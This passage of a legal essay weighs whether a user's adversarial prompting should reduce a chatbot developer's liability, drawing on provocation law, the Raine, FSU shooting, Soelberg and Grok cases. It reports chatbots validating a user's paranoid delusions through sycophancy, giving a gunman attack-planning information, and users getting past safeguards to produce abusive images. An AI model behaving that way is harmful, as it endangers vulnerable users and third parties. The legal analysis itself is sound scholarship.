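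An earlier case against another company, Character Technologies, might have provided some guidance. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims over its chatbot's design and warnings to proceed, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. A lawyer quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* said this type of litigation was untested and was particularly interested in how courts would divide fault between companies and users.

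The plaintiffs' lawyers expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each of the eight cases they first asked the court to combine, but those defences will be stronger in some cases than in others. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organization that represents several plaintiffs, announced a lawsuit in October over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. His family says that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. If that is true, he bypassed no safeguard, and OpenAI would have little misuse to cite.

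### Comparison with provocation trials

As in a provocation trial, someone has died, and the defendant says that the dead person's behaviour helps explain the death. The family has to listen while lawyers discuss that person's private life. Critics of provocation objected that the dead cannot answer. That objection applies here too, because Adam cannot explain what he meant when he said he was building a character.

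But the evidence is much better. The jury in *Ramage* heard the killer's account of a conversation that nobody else had witnessed, whereas the court in *Raine* can draw on a written record of what both the user and the chatbot wrote. The parties dispute how much of that record to show. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents quoted selected chats without enough context, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive material. The family then chose to keep only part of them sealed. It evidently thinks that Adam's words help its case, whereas victims' families in provocation trials rarely feel that way about the evidence.

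Unlike Ramage, OpenAI bears the burden of proving its defences of misuse and comparative fault, although the parents must prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death.

A provoked killer usually says that the victim wronged him or someone close to him. Adam did nothing to OpenAI except, at most, break terms the company wrote. Those terms exist partly to protect users like him, so it would be odd if breaking them reduced the protection OpenAI owed him. OpenAI is also asking for more than a provoked killer can get, since a successful misuse defence would remove its liability entirely.

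The charge of victim-blaming is fair when OpenAI treats Adam's breach of its terms as a reason he deserved less protection. A suicidal teenager who asks a forbidden question is showing the danger the prohibition was meant to address. The charge is also fair if lawyers present Adam's illness as a fault. Under a long-standing rule of tort law, a defendant must take the victim as it finds him, so an existing vulnerability does not excuse someone who made it worse.

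The charge is much weaker on causation. The parents say that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and isolated him from his family. OpenAI is entitled to test both claims by asking about his earlier suicidal thoughts, his relationships and anything else that was troubling him. A jury can consider how his life and conduct bear on causation without blaming him. The 100 referrals, by contrast, are evidence of what the product did.

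The memorial request falls somewhere in between. Above the Law's *OpenAI Asks Grieving Family For Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos* accepts that the isolation claim makes it reasonable to contact people who were close to Adam, but questions whether a memorial service is a proper place to look for evidence. A guest list might identify witnesses, but it is very weak evidence of how isolated he was, since people attend funerals for many reasons. OpenAI could have asked for the names of his friends instead.

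Judges can limit such evidence. In California, they can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Social media companies and the teenagers suing them have similarly argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Violence at home could be another cause of a teenager's distress, but it is not the teenager's fault.

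### Claimants who procure a defamatory statement

In defamation law, a claimant who consented to the publication of a false and damaging statement cannot recover for it, and deliberately inviting the statement can count as consent. For example, if a man suspects his former employer of speaking badly of him and asks a friend to pose as a new employer and request a reference, so that he can sue over the answer, many American courts would reject his claim.

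However, someone who honestly tries to find out what others are saying about him does not consent to their repeating it. With a chatbot, the question of consent may not arise, because defamation requires publication to someone other than the claimant. A person who coaxes a chatbot into accusing him of a crime, and is the only one to read the accusation, has no claim. Consent matters if he gets a friend to type the prompts, because the friend then reads the accusation.

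This resembles self-induced provocation, except that the goading produces grounds for a lawsuit rather than an excuse for violence. But nothing suggests that Adam Raine wanted a harmful answer so that someone could sue over it, and the user in case A does not have that motive either. A rule against manufactured claims would therefore do little to help OpenAI.

No court appears to have applied the rule to a chatbot. The closest AI case is *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that it was not liable because the journalist knew the output was false and its terms warned users about errors. In January 2024, the judge refused to dismiss the case (Ballard Spahr, 2024).

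OpenAI won in May 2025. The court held, among other things, that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The journalist's knowledge as the user therefore helped defeat the claim, even though he was not the claimant and had not been acting for Walters.

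## When the user harms someone else

In case B, the user spends an evening getting instructions for an incendiary device out of a chatbot and then injures a stranger. Unlike the person killed in an ordinary provocation case, the stranger provoked nobody and may never have used a chatbot. If the company owes less because the user worked hard to get the output, the stranger receives less compensation unless the user can pay the difference.

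The nearest provocation case is *Scriva*, where an enraged father killed a bystander and the court would not let him plead provocation. In a civil suit on similar facts, the court would ask whether the user's crime is a superseding cause. If it is, the company owes nothing. Otherwise, a negligent company is liable to the victim, and the user's guilt mainly affects how the law divides the damages between the two.

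### When a crime breaks the link

Courts used to treat most deliberate crimes as superseding causes. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline leaked into a street from a derailed tank car, a man struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. The Kentucky court held that a negligent railway would be liable if the man had struck the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railway did not have to expect such a crime.

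The modern rule is less generous to defendants. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, still treats a deliberate crime as superseding when the defendant merely gave the criminal an opportunity, unless the defendant should have realized that someone was likely to take it. Its rule is stricter when the risk of crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A hotel that leaves a broken lock on a guest's door cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. Locks exist to keep burglars out, so a duty to repair them would be worthless if a burglary relieved the hotel of liability.

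Safeguards against dangerous requests are meant to prevent users from harming others. If a court decides that a developer had a duty to stop its model from explaining how to make an incendiary device, it can hardly hold that the resulting attack relieves the developer of liability. It is harder to decide whether the developer had that duty.

People generally have no duty to control what strangers do, but two California cases show how a duty can arise. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him in separate cars, and one forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcasts had created the danger. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that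 he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The same court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

*Weirum* is the better precedent for a claimant who says a chatbot encouraged or assisted a crime, and *Tarasoff* for one who says the company should have recognized a dangerous user and warned somebody.

English courts look closely at whether the defendant had control over the person who caused the harm. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervising officers and damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because the officers had custody of them. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The owner was not liable, since it had no control over the vandals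 and did not know of earlier attempts to start fires there. A chatbot company falls somewhere between these two defendants, because it has no custody of its users but can read their messages, refuse their requests and close their accounts.

### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI the next year. As Martin reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and about when and where an attack would harm the most people. Joshi said that OpenAI knew this would happen and that "it was only a matter of time before it happened again". The accused, Phoenix Ikner, had pleaded not guilty.

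Joshi accuses OpenAI of negligence, battery and wrongful death, according to Engadget's *OpenAI sued by spouse of FSU shooting victim*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information widely available on the internet, and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

This defence differs from the one OpenAI used in *Raine*, where it blamed the user for getting round its safeguards. If Ikner asked factual questions and received public information, he did not need adversarial prompting, and the answers were not provoked outputs. OpenAI's argument is about causation, because a gunman who could have found the same facts elsewhere might have carried out the same attack. That argument is reasonable for each separate fact, but weaker if the chatbot gathered the facts and applied them to a particular campus, which saves a planner effort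 that a search engine would not.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The first argument depends on what OpenAI had to foresee. It may have known that some users would ask for help with violence without knowing that this user would attack this university. OpenAI would have needed to know about the particular user to warn the police, but only about the general risk to train a model to refuse certain questions. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), Florida's Supreme Court held that a duty of care arises when a defendant's activity creates a foreseeable zone of risk to others, even if the defendant could not foresee the exact accident. That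 holding helps Joshi if she argues that ChatGPT should have declined to answer.

OpenAI is in a stronger position on the duty to warn. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeal court refused to follow *Tarasoff*, partly because it thought psychiatrists could not reliably predict violence. If a psychiatrist has no such duty towards a patient's victim, a court may be reluctant to impose one on a chatbot company. But OpenAI has a complete record of what its users typed, while few psychiatrists have a complete record of what their patients said.

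If Joshi wins, OpenAI may not be able to reduce its share of the liability by blaming the gunman. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown attacker shot a man in a shop's car park. Florida's Supreme Court held that the jury could not divide the fault between the businesses that had failed to provide security and the criminal they should have guarded against. Florida's legislature has since changed this rule for property owners, but OpenAI is not being sued as one. Where the rule still applies, a careless defendant cannot shift part of the loss onto the person whose crime it had a duty to prevent, whereas the argument from provocation would require that it could.

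Joshi has also had to answer a free-speech argument, and told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Another federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, was not persuaded by a similar defence at an early stage of the earlier case against Character Technologies. Futurism quotes her ruling that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Her decision does not bind the judge in Joshi's case.

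Even if chatbot outputs are speech, the First Amendment does not protect all instructions for committing crimes. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a hired killer had followed a published manual for contract killers, and a federal appeals court allowed the victims' relatives to sue the publisher. However, the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and it trains its models to refuse such requests.

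The court appears not to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026. A survivor of the shooting has separately sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

### The criminal investigation in Florida

Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring of 2026, after reviewing Ikner's chat logs. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) bases the investigation on Florida law, under which a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible for it as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

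The comparison leaves out the main obstacle to a prosecution, which is proving intent. To convict someone as an accomplice, Florida prosecutors must prove that the person consciously intended the crime to take place. Because ChatGPT is not a legal person, they would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had that intent, and carelessness would not be enough. Uthmeier acknowledged the difficulty, saying that his office would be in "uncharted territory" (Law360, *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*).

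The prosecutors mainly subpoenaed evidence of what OpenAI knew and did. They requested its policies and training materials on users who threaten themselves or others, its rules on reporting possible crimes to the police, and every change to those policies between March 2024 and April 2026. They also requested organization charts and a list of employees who worked on ChatGPT. These documents could show that OpenAI noticed a risk and ignored it. That evidence would be more useful in a negligence case than in a murder prosecution.

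No charges appear to have been brought by early December. WFSU reported in September that Uthmeier planned to seek new criminal penalties, so he may doubt that the existing law is enough.

Florida's civil lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman is separate from the investigation. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) describes it as the first by any state over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

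### The Soelberg killing and suicide

On August 5, 2025, in Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT over the preceding months. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court over her death, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his suicide. The same conversations allegedly harmed both a user and a person who had no part in them.

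According to the complaints, the chatbot reinforced Soelberg's belief that his family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame two design features, the chatbot's tendency to agree with users (sycophancy) and a memory that accumulated his earlier conversations. The plaintiffs say an ordinary customer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and endanger the people named in them.

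Soelberg told the chatbot what he believed, and it allegedly agreed with him. Nothing in these allegations resembles adversarial prompting. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* uses "provoked" for what the chatbot did to him, whereas in the argument from provocation the user provokes the chatbot.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suicide case because the state case covered the same events. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court stand aside for a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, writing that two questions are "not necessarily coextensive": whether the model encouraged delusions and "third-party harm" in a way that caused Adams's death, and whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused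 Soelberg's suicide.

Seeborg ruled on which court should hear the case and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. But one of his reasons matters for liability too. A claim for failure to warn depends on the risks the defendant knew about, and OpenAI may have known more about the risk to suicidal users than about the risk that deluded users would attack their relatives, or the reverse. Evidence that it knew about the first risk would not prove that it knew about the second.

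Soelberg's conduct could also affect the two claims differently. In his own estate's case, a jury might reduce the damages for his share of the fault, subject to any allowance the law makes for his mental state. Adams was not at fault. OpenAI could try to treat her son's violence as a superseding cause, but if ChatGPT created or strengthened his belief that she was trying to kill him, the violence resulted from the defect rather than from an independent source. OpenAI would have a better argument that he would have formed the same belief anyway. The federal complaint offers some support for this, since it mentions his alcohol abuse and describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe".

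### Grok and images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images without their consent. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) adds that Musk promoted the trend.

The social network X, which Musk also controlled, had recently added Grok's editing tools to its service. A stranger could take a photograph from someone's post, have Grok alter it, and publish the result on the same site, as Popular AI explains in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Many users therefore needed no special skill, and the people in the photographs had only posted them or appeared in someone else's post.

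In January, Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That is a fair statement of the user's responsibility, but it doesn't address xAI's. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations into whether X had met its legal duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. X limited some image features to paying customers. Virginia's attorney general says people could still produce abusive images afterwards, which is unsurprising, because requiring a subscription doesn't change which images the tool will make.

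In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man who was already facing charges of sexually exploiting minors. It said he had breached its terms by engineering prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls the suit the first known case brought by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI wants damages and a court order against him.

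If xAI's account is true, this is the clearest example of a provoked output in the three disputes. But a company can pursue such a user without asking to have its own liability to the victims reduced. It can compensate them first and then try to recover the money from the user. The lawsuit leaves open whether the safeguards he allegedly defeated were adequate. Stanciuc notes that xAI was at the same time defending cases on the opposite theory, including one in London's High Court about whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

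The plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California go further, alleging that xAI knowingly lets Grok create such images and then trains it on the outputs, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If they prove this, xAI will find it very difficult to argue that the users' conduct was an unforeseen intervention.

Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026. The defendants include X and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed xAI. Both states say the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon adds that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement, omission and unfair tactic as a separate violation, which could make the total much larger.

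X's safety team replied the same day that its rules prohibit these images, that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that the company had since tightened them. This reply is a limited defense against claims of this type, because a company that overstates its safeguards has misled its customers whatever a user does later, and the states do not have to trace each image to a careless decision. It could still help the companies if their safeguards were as good as they said and only unusually determined users defeated them. Both cases are unresolved.

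### Who should bear the loss

Everyone in this debate agrees that a user who commits a crime should pay for the harm. They disagree about whether the company or the injured stranger should bear the loss when the user is dead, in prison or penniless.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues for holding designers responsible because they can change how many users succeed in committing crimes, even if they cannot tell which users will try. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and will help ten of them injure someone this year. The company cannot identify the ten beforehand. But if a new filter would stop five of the attacks, the company can choose to install it, which neither the victims nor the other users can do.

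This is close to the principle, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. Another advantage is that a company can spread the cost over all its customers, while a victim cannot.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objects that liability for general tools would end them. Nobody can predict everything people might do with a general-purpose model, and a developer who had to pay for all of it might decide not to release one. Sellers of kitchen knives do not have to pay for stabbings, and most people would think it absurd to make them.

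The knife comparison works because no one can make a knife that cuts vegetables but not people. It is less convincing where a safer design would keep nearly all of the product's usefulness. A chatbot can refuse to undress strangers in photographs and still edit holiday pictures, but one that refuses every question about firearms is less useful to hunters, novelists and police officers. Howard's objection is therefore stronger against liability for the answers in the Florida case than against liability for the images in the Grok case.

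Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence. Suppose users carry out ten attacks with the help of a company's model, and a filter would have stopped five of them. Under negligence, a court would weigh the harm from those five attacks against the expense of the filter and the harmless requests it would wrongly refuse. If the company should have installed the filter and did not, it would be liable to the victims of those five attacks. It would not have to pay for the other five, which no reasonable precaution would have stopped. Under strict liability it would pay for all ten, even though it does not receive all the benefits that its model brings to other people. Ramakrishnan worries that this mismatch could discourage useful activity.

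Under a negligence rule, the five people whom a reasonable company could not have protected receive no compensation from the company. The others must prove which precaution was missing and that it would have worked, although the company holds most of the evidence. A victim of the Florida shooting, for example, would have to show what a better version of ChatGPT would have answered and that the gunman would then have given up. Ramakrishnan's proposal for outside checks before release would help victims prove which precaution was missing, because the checks would create an independent record of what the company knew.

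Pearson's proposal to protect users who are merely careless would not help the Florida gunman or the people who used Grok to humiliate strangers, since they acted deliberately. It could matter in case C, where the user asks an honest question about cleaning products and the wrong answer leads to his flatmate's injury. If the law protects the user there, the flatmate can recover only from the company. If the law also reduced companies' liability for all harm that results from a user's actions, the flatmate could not recover the rest of his losses from anyone.

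### What developers and deployers can prevent

OpenAI both built GPT-4o and offered it to the public through ChatGPT, so a court can consider all of its precautions together. When one company builds a model and another offers it to the public, each should answer for the precautions it could have taken.

The developer decides what goes into the training data, which requests the model learns to refuse, and how much testing to do before release. The deployer decides who can use the product and for what. It may know a user's age, see repeated attempts to get around a refusal, and be able to suspend the account. In the Grok case, xAI was better placed to train the model not to sexualize photographs of real people. X could have prevented users from using the image editor on other people's posts, or stopped the images from spreading.

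Suppose the user in case B had used a homework app built on another company's model. If the model readily explains how to make incendiary devices in any product, the developer is mainly at fault. If the developer's safeguards worked and the app's owner switched them off to make the answers more entertaining, the owner is more to blame. The Chinese courts reasoned similarly about the deployers who had rewritten their system prompts.

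A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, gives up most of its control over the model. Anyone can then run the model privately, and the developer cannot read the conversations, block a user or withdraw the copies. Partly for this reason, Howard has urged lawmakers to regulate the deployment of AI in products but not the release of models. This lack of control is a good reason not to blame the developer for failing to monitor a user. It is a weaker defence of the decision to publish, because the developer knows beforehand that users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and that it will be unable to stop them.

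## The analogy tested premise by premise

Provocation reduces murder to manslaughter, so the literal defence could help only a developer that had committed murder. English law does not allow a murder charge against a company. Some American states might, but American homicide prosecutions of companies usually concern safety failures, not anger.

### Whether a company can commit murder

In England and Wales, a company can be guilty only of offences that carry a fine, because a court cannot imprison it, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*. This rules out murder, which carries a mandatory life sentence. The judge in *R v ICR Haulage* (1944) gave a similar reason when the penalty was death. He said that a court would not "stultify itself" by holding a trial that could not end in an effective sentence, in a passage reproduced on the website TaxTMI. *The Criminal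 Liability of Corporations*, an older Canadian article, also lists murder and bigamy as crimes that only natural persons can commit.

Parliament has made companies much easier to convict. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, since June 29, 2026, an organisation is guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the scope of their authority. But the rule covers only offences that a corporate body can commit, according to rradar, so it does not appear to extend to murder.

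A company that causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care can instead be guilty of corporate manslaughter. The breach must have contributed more than minimally to the death, under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance, and senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach. A company facing this charge cannot use provocation as a defence, because the partial defences apply only to murder.

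American law varies by state. In *Granite Construction Co. v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Court of Appeal allowed prosecutors to charge a company with manslaughter after seven workers died building a power plant. The company argued that corporations could commit crimes against property but not against people. The court disagreed, pointing out that managers can save money by cutting safety precautions.

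After a plane crash, Florida prosecutors went further and charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with 110 counts of third-degree murder and 110 of manslaughter, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. In Florida, third-degree murder is an unintended killing in the course of certain felonies, so the prosecutors did not have to allege that anyone at SabreTech wanted to kill. They later dropped all 220 charges in a plea bargain. SabreTech pleaded no contest to a hazardous-materials charge and its parent company gave $500,000 to charity, according to News On 6's *Victims' relatives critical of airline repair company's plea bargain in ValuJet crash* (2001).

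Prosecutors can also charge the people who run a company. After Stefan Golab died of cyanide poisoning at an Illinois plant in 1983, a court convicted three executives of murder and two companies of involuntary manslaughter. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that an appeal court overturned the convictions because it found that they contradicted each other.

The literal defence comes closest to being possible in California. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), a woman's dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs, or got out of control. The state's Supreme Court held that a person who knowingly endangers another's life can be guilty of murder without meaning to kill. It had already held in *People v. Lasko* (2000) that heat of passion can reduce this kind of murder to manslaughter too. If prosecutors brought such a charge against a developer,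 the company could in theory plead provocation. But nobody trains a language model in the heat of passion, and the company would have to show that its decision-makers had acted in that state and that the person who died had provoked them.

### The charges a developer might face

Law professors told the news agency AFP that the most plausible charges over the Florida State University shooting would be negligence or recklessness, according to The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). One of them, Matthew Tokson, thought a strong case would probably need internal documents showing that the company had recognized the risks but had not taken them seriously enough.

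Earlier cases suggest that recklessness is hard to prove. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* discusses Ford's trial for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors said that executives had known about the defect and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, and not the company. *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that a developer's awareness of general risks is unlikely to be enough. The risk of prosecution would be greater if the developer had received repeated, credible warnings about a specific and serious harm and refused to adopt feasible safeguards.

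Prosecutors could also accuse a company of aiding a user's crime, but they would have to prove that it intended to help. Managers of Backpage, a website for classified advertisements, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Several were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx gave illegal online pharmacies the same delivery service it gave other customers, and the Justice Department dropped its case four days into the trial. A developer that offers a general-purpose chatbot and tries to block criminal requests looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

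Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating OpenAI on this theory. Even if he could prove that OpenAI had the necessary intention, provocation would not help the company, because the people who died at Florida State University had done nothing to it.

Uthmeier's proposed penalties for companies include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and possibly a suspension of business in Florida, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that his office did not release the full wording of the proposal. It is therefore unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove that a company knew about a crime or meant to assist it.

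The literal defence fails, but a developer might still deserve a reduction for similar reasons. That depends on the five premises.

### Premise 1: another person's conduct can reduce blame

The first premise is true but weaker than it sounds, because England and New South Wales still have narrow partial defences, and judges in the four Australian states that abolished provocation can consider it when sentencing.

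The law doesn't generally reduce a person's blame because somebody pressed them to do wrong. A dealer who sells drugs after an hour of begging commits the same offence as one who sells immediately. An adversarial user resembles the dealer's customer more than the victim in a provocation case, because the user asks for the very thing the company should not supply, while the victim rarely asks the defendant to kill anyone.

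A defender could reply that a judge might be more lenient with the reluctant dealer. That seems fair, but the leniency would reflect his efforts to refuse. If he had been happy to sell from the start, an hour of unnecessary begging would not make him less blameworthy.

### Premise 2: the reduction is justified

The best support for the second premise comes from Australia, where the legislatures that abolished the defence still let courts consider provocation at sentencing. But this supports only a lighter penalty for a developer, not a different verdict.

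The reasons for a lighter sentence have also become narrower. Under the test in *Freeman*, the offender needs a justifiable sense of having been wronged. A user who lies to a chatbot wrongs the company in a minor way by breaking its terms of use, and xAI has sued a user for this. But nobody would compare a broken contract to a rape or a violent assault, and the company can sue for its losses without injuring anyone.

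The excuse rationale, which treats provocation as a concession to human frailty, does not support the analogy either. Developers can say that companies consist of frail people who work under pressure, but the pressure to release a model quickly comes from competitors, investors and managers, not from the user who later tries to get round its safeguards.

A developer also doesn't need a partial defence to escape a fixed punishment. The maximum penalty for corporate manslaughter is an unlimited fine, and the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline gives a range from £180,000 to £20 million. A judge who thinks a company is less to blame can impose a smaller fine. The conviction would still carry a stigma, which Tokson thought could seriously damage a company's reputation even if the sentence were modest. But provocation reduces a killer's conviction from murder to manslaughter,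 and a developer convicted of manslaughter already has that lesser label.

### Premise 3: the user stands in the provoker's place

A chatbot responds to the user, but the company is the defendant. The best way to connect the two is to treat the chatbot like an employee. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for its benefit. Just Security expects similar liability for the acts of AI agents to become increasingly likely. If a court attributed a chatbot's conduct to its developer, it would seem unfair to ignore what led the chatbot to behave that way.

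The UKJT rejects vicarious liability for an AI in England, and the American lawsuits mainly concern the company's own decisions. A provoker acts before the defendant does anything wrong, but the company makes most of these decisions before the user types anything. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly only after OpenAI had released GPT-4o, so nothing he wrote could have caused OpenAI to shorten its safety testing, if it did so.

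Some of the company's decisions come after the user's requests. The user in case B rewords his request after each refusal, and the deployer could notice this and suspend his account. This order of events matches a provocation case, where repeated insults reduce a killer's blame by making his anger easier to understand. But repeated attempts to obtain instructions for an incendiary device increase the deployer's blame because they give it more warning. The deployer has a better excuse if the user hid what he was doing, for example by spreading his requests across several accounts.

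Adversarial prompting also works differently from provocation. The user in case A gives a false reason for her question, which is closer to deception. A pharmacist who fills a forged prescription has done nothing wrong if the forgery was good and he made the usual checks, but he was careless if the signature was an obvious fake. Neither judgment depends on whether he lost self-control.

Prompts that gradually weaken a model's safeguards look more like provocation. OpenAI has admitted that parts of its model's safety training may degrade in long conversations, much as a person's patience can run out. But a person cannot redesign his temper, while a company can test a model for this weakness, retrain it or limit the length of conversations.

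Finally, the user is often not the victim. The stranger in case B did nothing wrong, so the developer can rely only on the excuse rationale, which rarely helps a defendant who kills a bystander.

### Premise 4: the reasons for leniency apply to a developer

A company that designs, tests and releases a product has not lost self-control. It also knows what to expect, because its testers have already tried many of the methods that adversarial users will try. A killer who had spent months rehearsing his reaction to an insult would find it very hard to plead provocation.

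Defenders of the analogy can correctly answer that blame comes in degrees even when no one loses self-control. English judges sentencing a company for manslaughter consider how foreseeable serious injury was and how far the company fell below the proper standard. A developer that spent heavily on safeguards and missed one unusual technique is less to blame than one that never tested its model.

However, this answer makes the user's conduct much less important, because the user's effort is then only evidence of how good the safeguards were, and sometimes poor evidence. Suppose one developer has good safeguards, and a user spends a whole evening disguising requests to get past them. Another developer has no safeguards, but its user doesn't know this and spends an evening on the same disguises. The users behaved identically, yet the second developer is far more to blame. If the first user then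 posts the successful prompt online, somebody else can paste it in a minute later with hardly any effort, although the safeguards are exactly as good as they were.

The defender could correctly say that the second developer's output was not provoked, because the model would have given the same answer to a plain request. But a court can only find this out by examining what the model does in ordinary use. A Munich court took this approach in 2025, when it held OpenAI responsible for reproducing song lyrics in response to simple prompts.

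Blame, unlike damages, is not a fixed total that the parties must divide. Damages are limited because the wrongdoers together should pay no more than the victim's loss. But if two people plan a burglary together, neither is half as guilty as someone who plans one alone. Similarly, an adversarial user may deserve severe punishment without the developer deserving any less.

English sentencing practice offers little support for reducing a sentence because of the victim's behaviour. Under the guideline on health and safety offences, victims' actions are unlikely to count as contributory events. Employers must protect people whose carelessness about their own safety is foreseeable. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot company if it can foresee that users in distress will disguise their questions.

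### Premise 5: no harm to victims or safety

Reducing liability can make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. Suppose a filter would cost a developer £3 million, including the value of the harmless requests it would wrongly refuse, and would prevent £5 million of harm from adversarial prompting. A developer liable for all of this harm would install the filter. If courts halved its liability because users had provoked the outputs, it would owe only £2.5 million without the filter and would save money by leaving it out. If they reduced its liability by 30%, it would owe £3.5 million and should still install the filter. A small reduction might therefore not change the developer's decision, but courts would rarely know in advance how small it had to be.

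The developer might argue that determined users will move to a model with weaker safeguards. To the extent that they do, the filter prevents less than £5 million of harm. If the real figure were £2 million, a reasonable developer would not have to install the filter, and a court could reach that result without any discount for provocation.

Full liability could also make developers too cautious, but reducing liability for provoked outputs is a poor remedy because it would help a developer with careless safeguards as much as one with suitably strict ones.

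Reducing the developer's liability would do little to improve users' behaviour. The user in case B already faces prison and a claim for all of the stranger's loss. A person in distress, as in case A, is unlikely to consider how a disguised request might affect a future claim for compensation. A reduction might deter someone who elicits an output in order to sue, but courts can reject that person's claim without reducing anyone else's.

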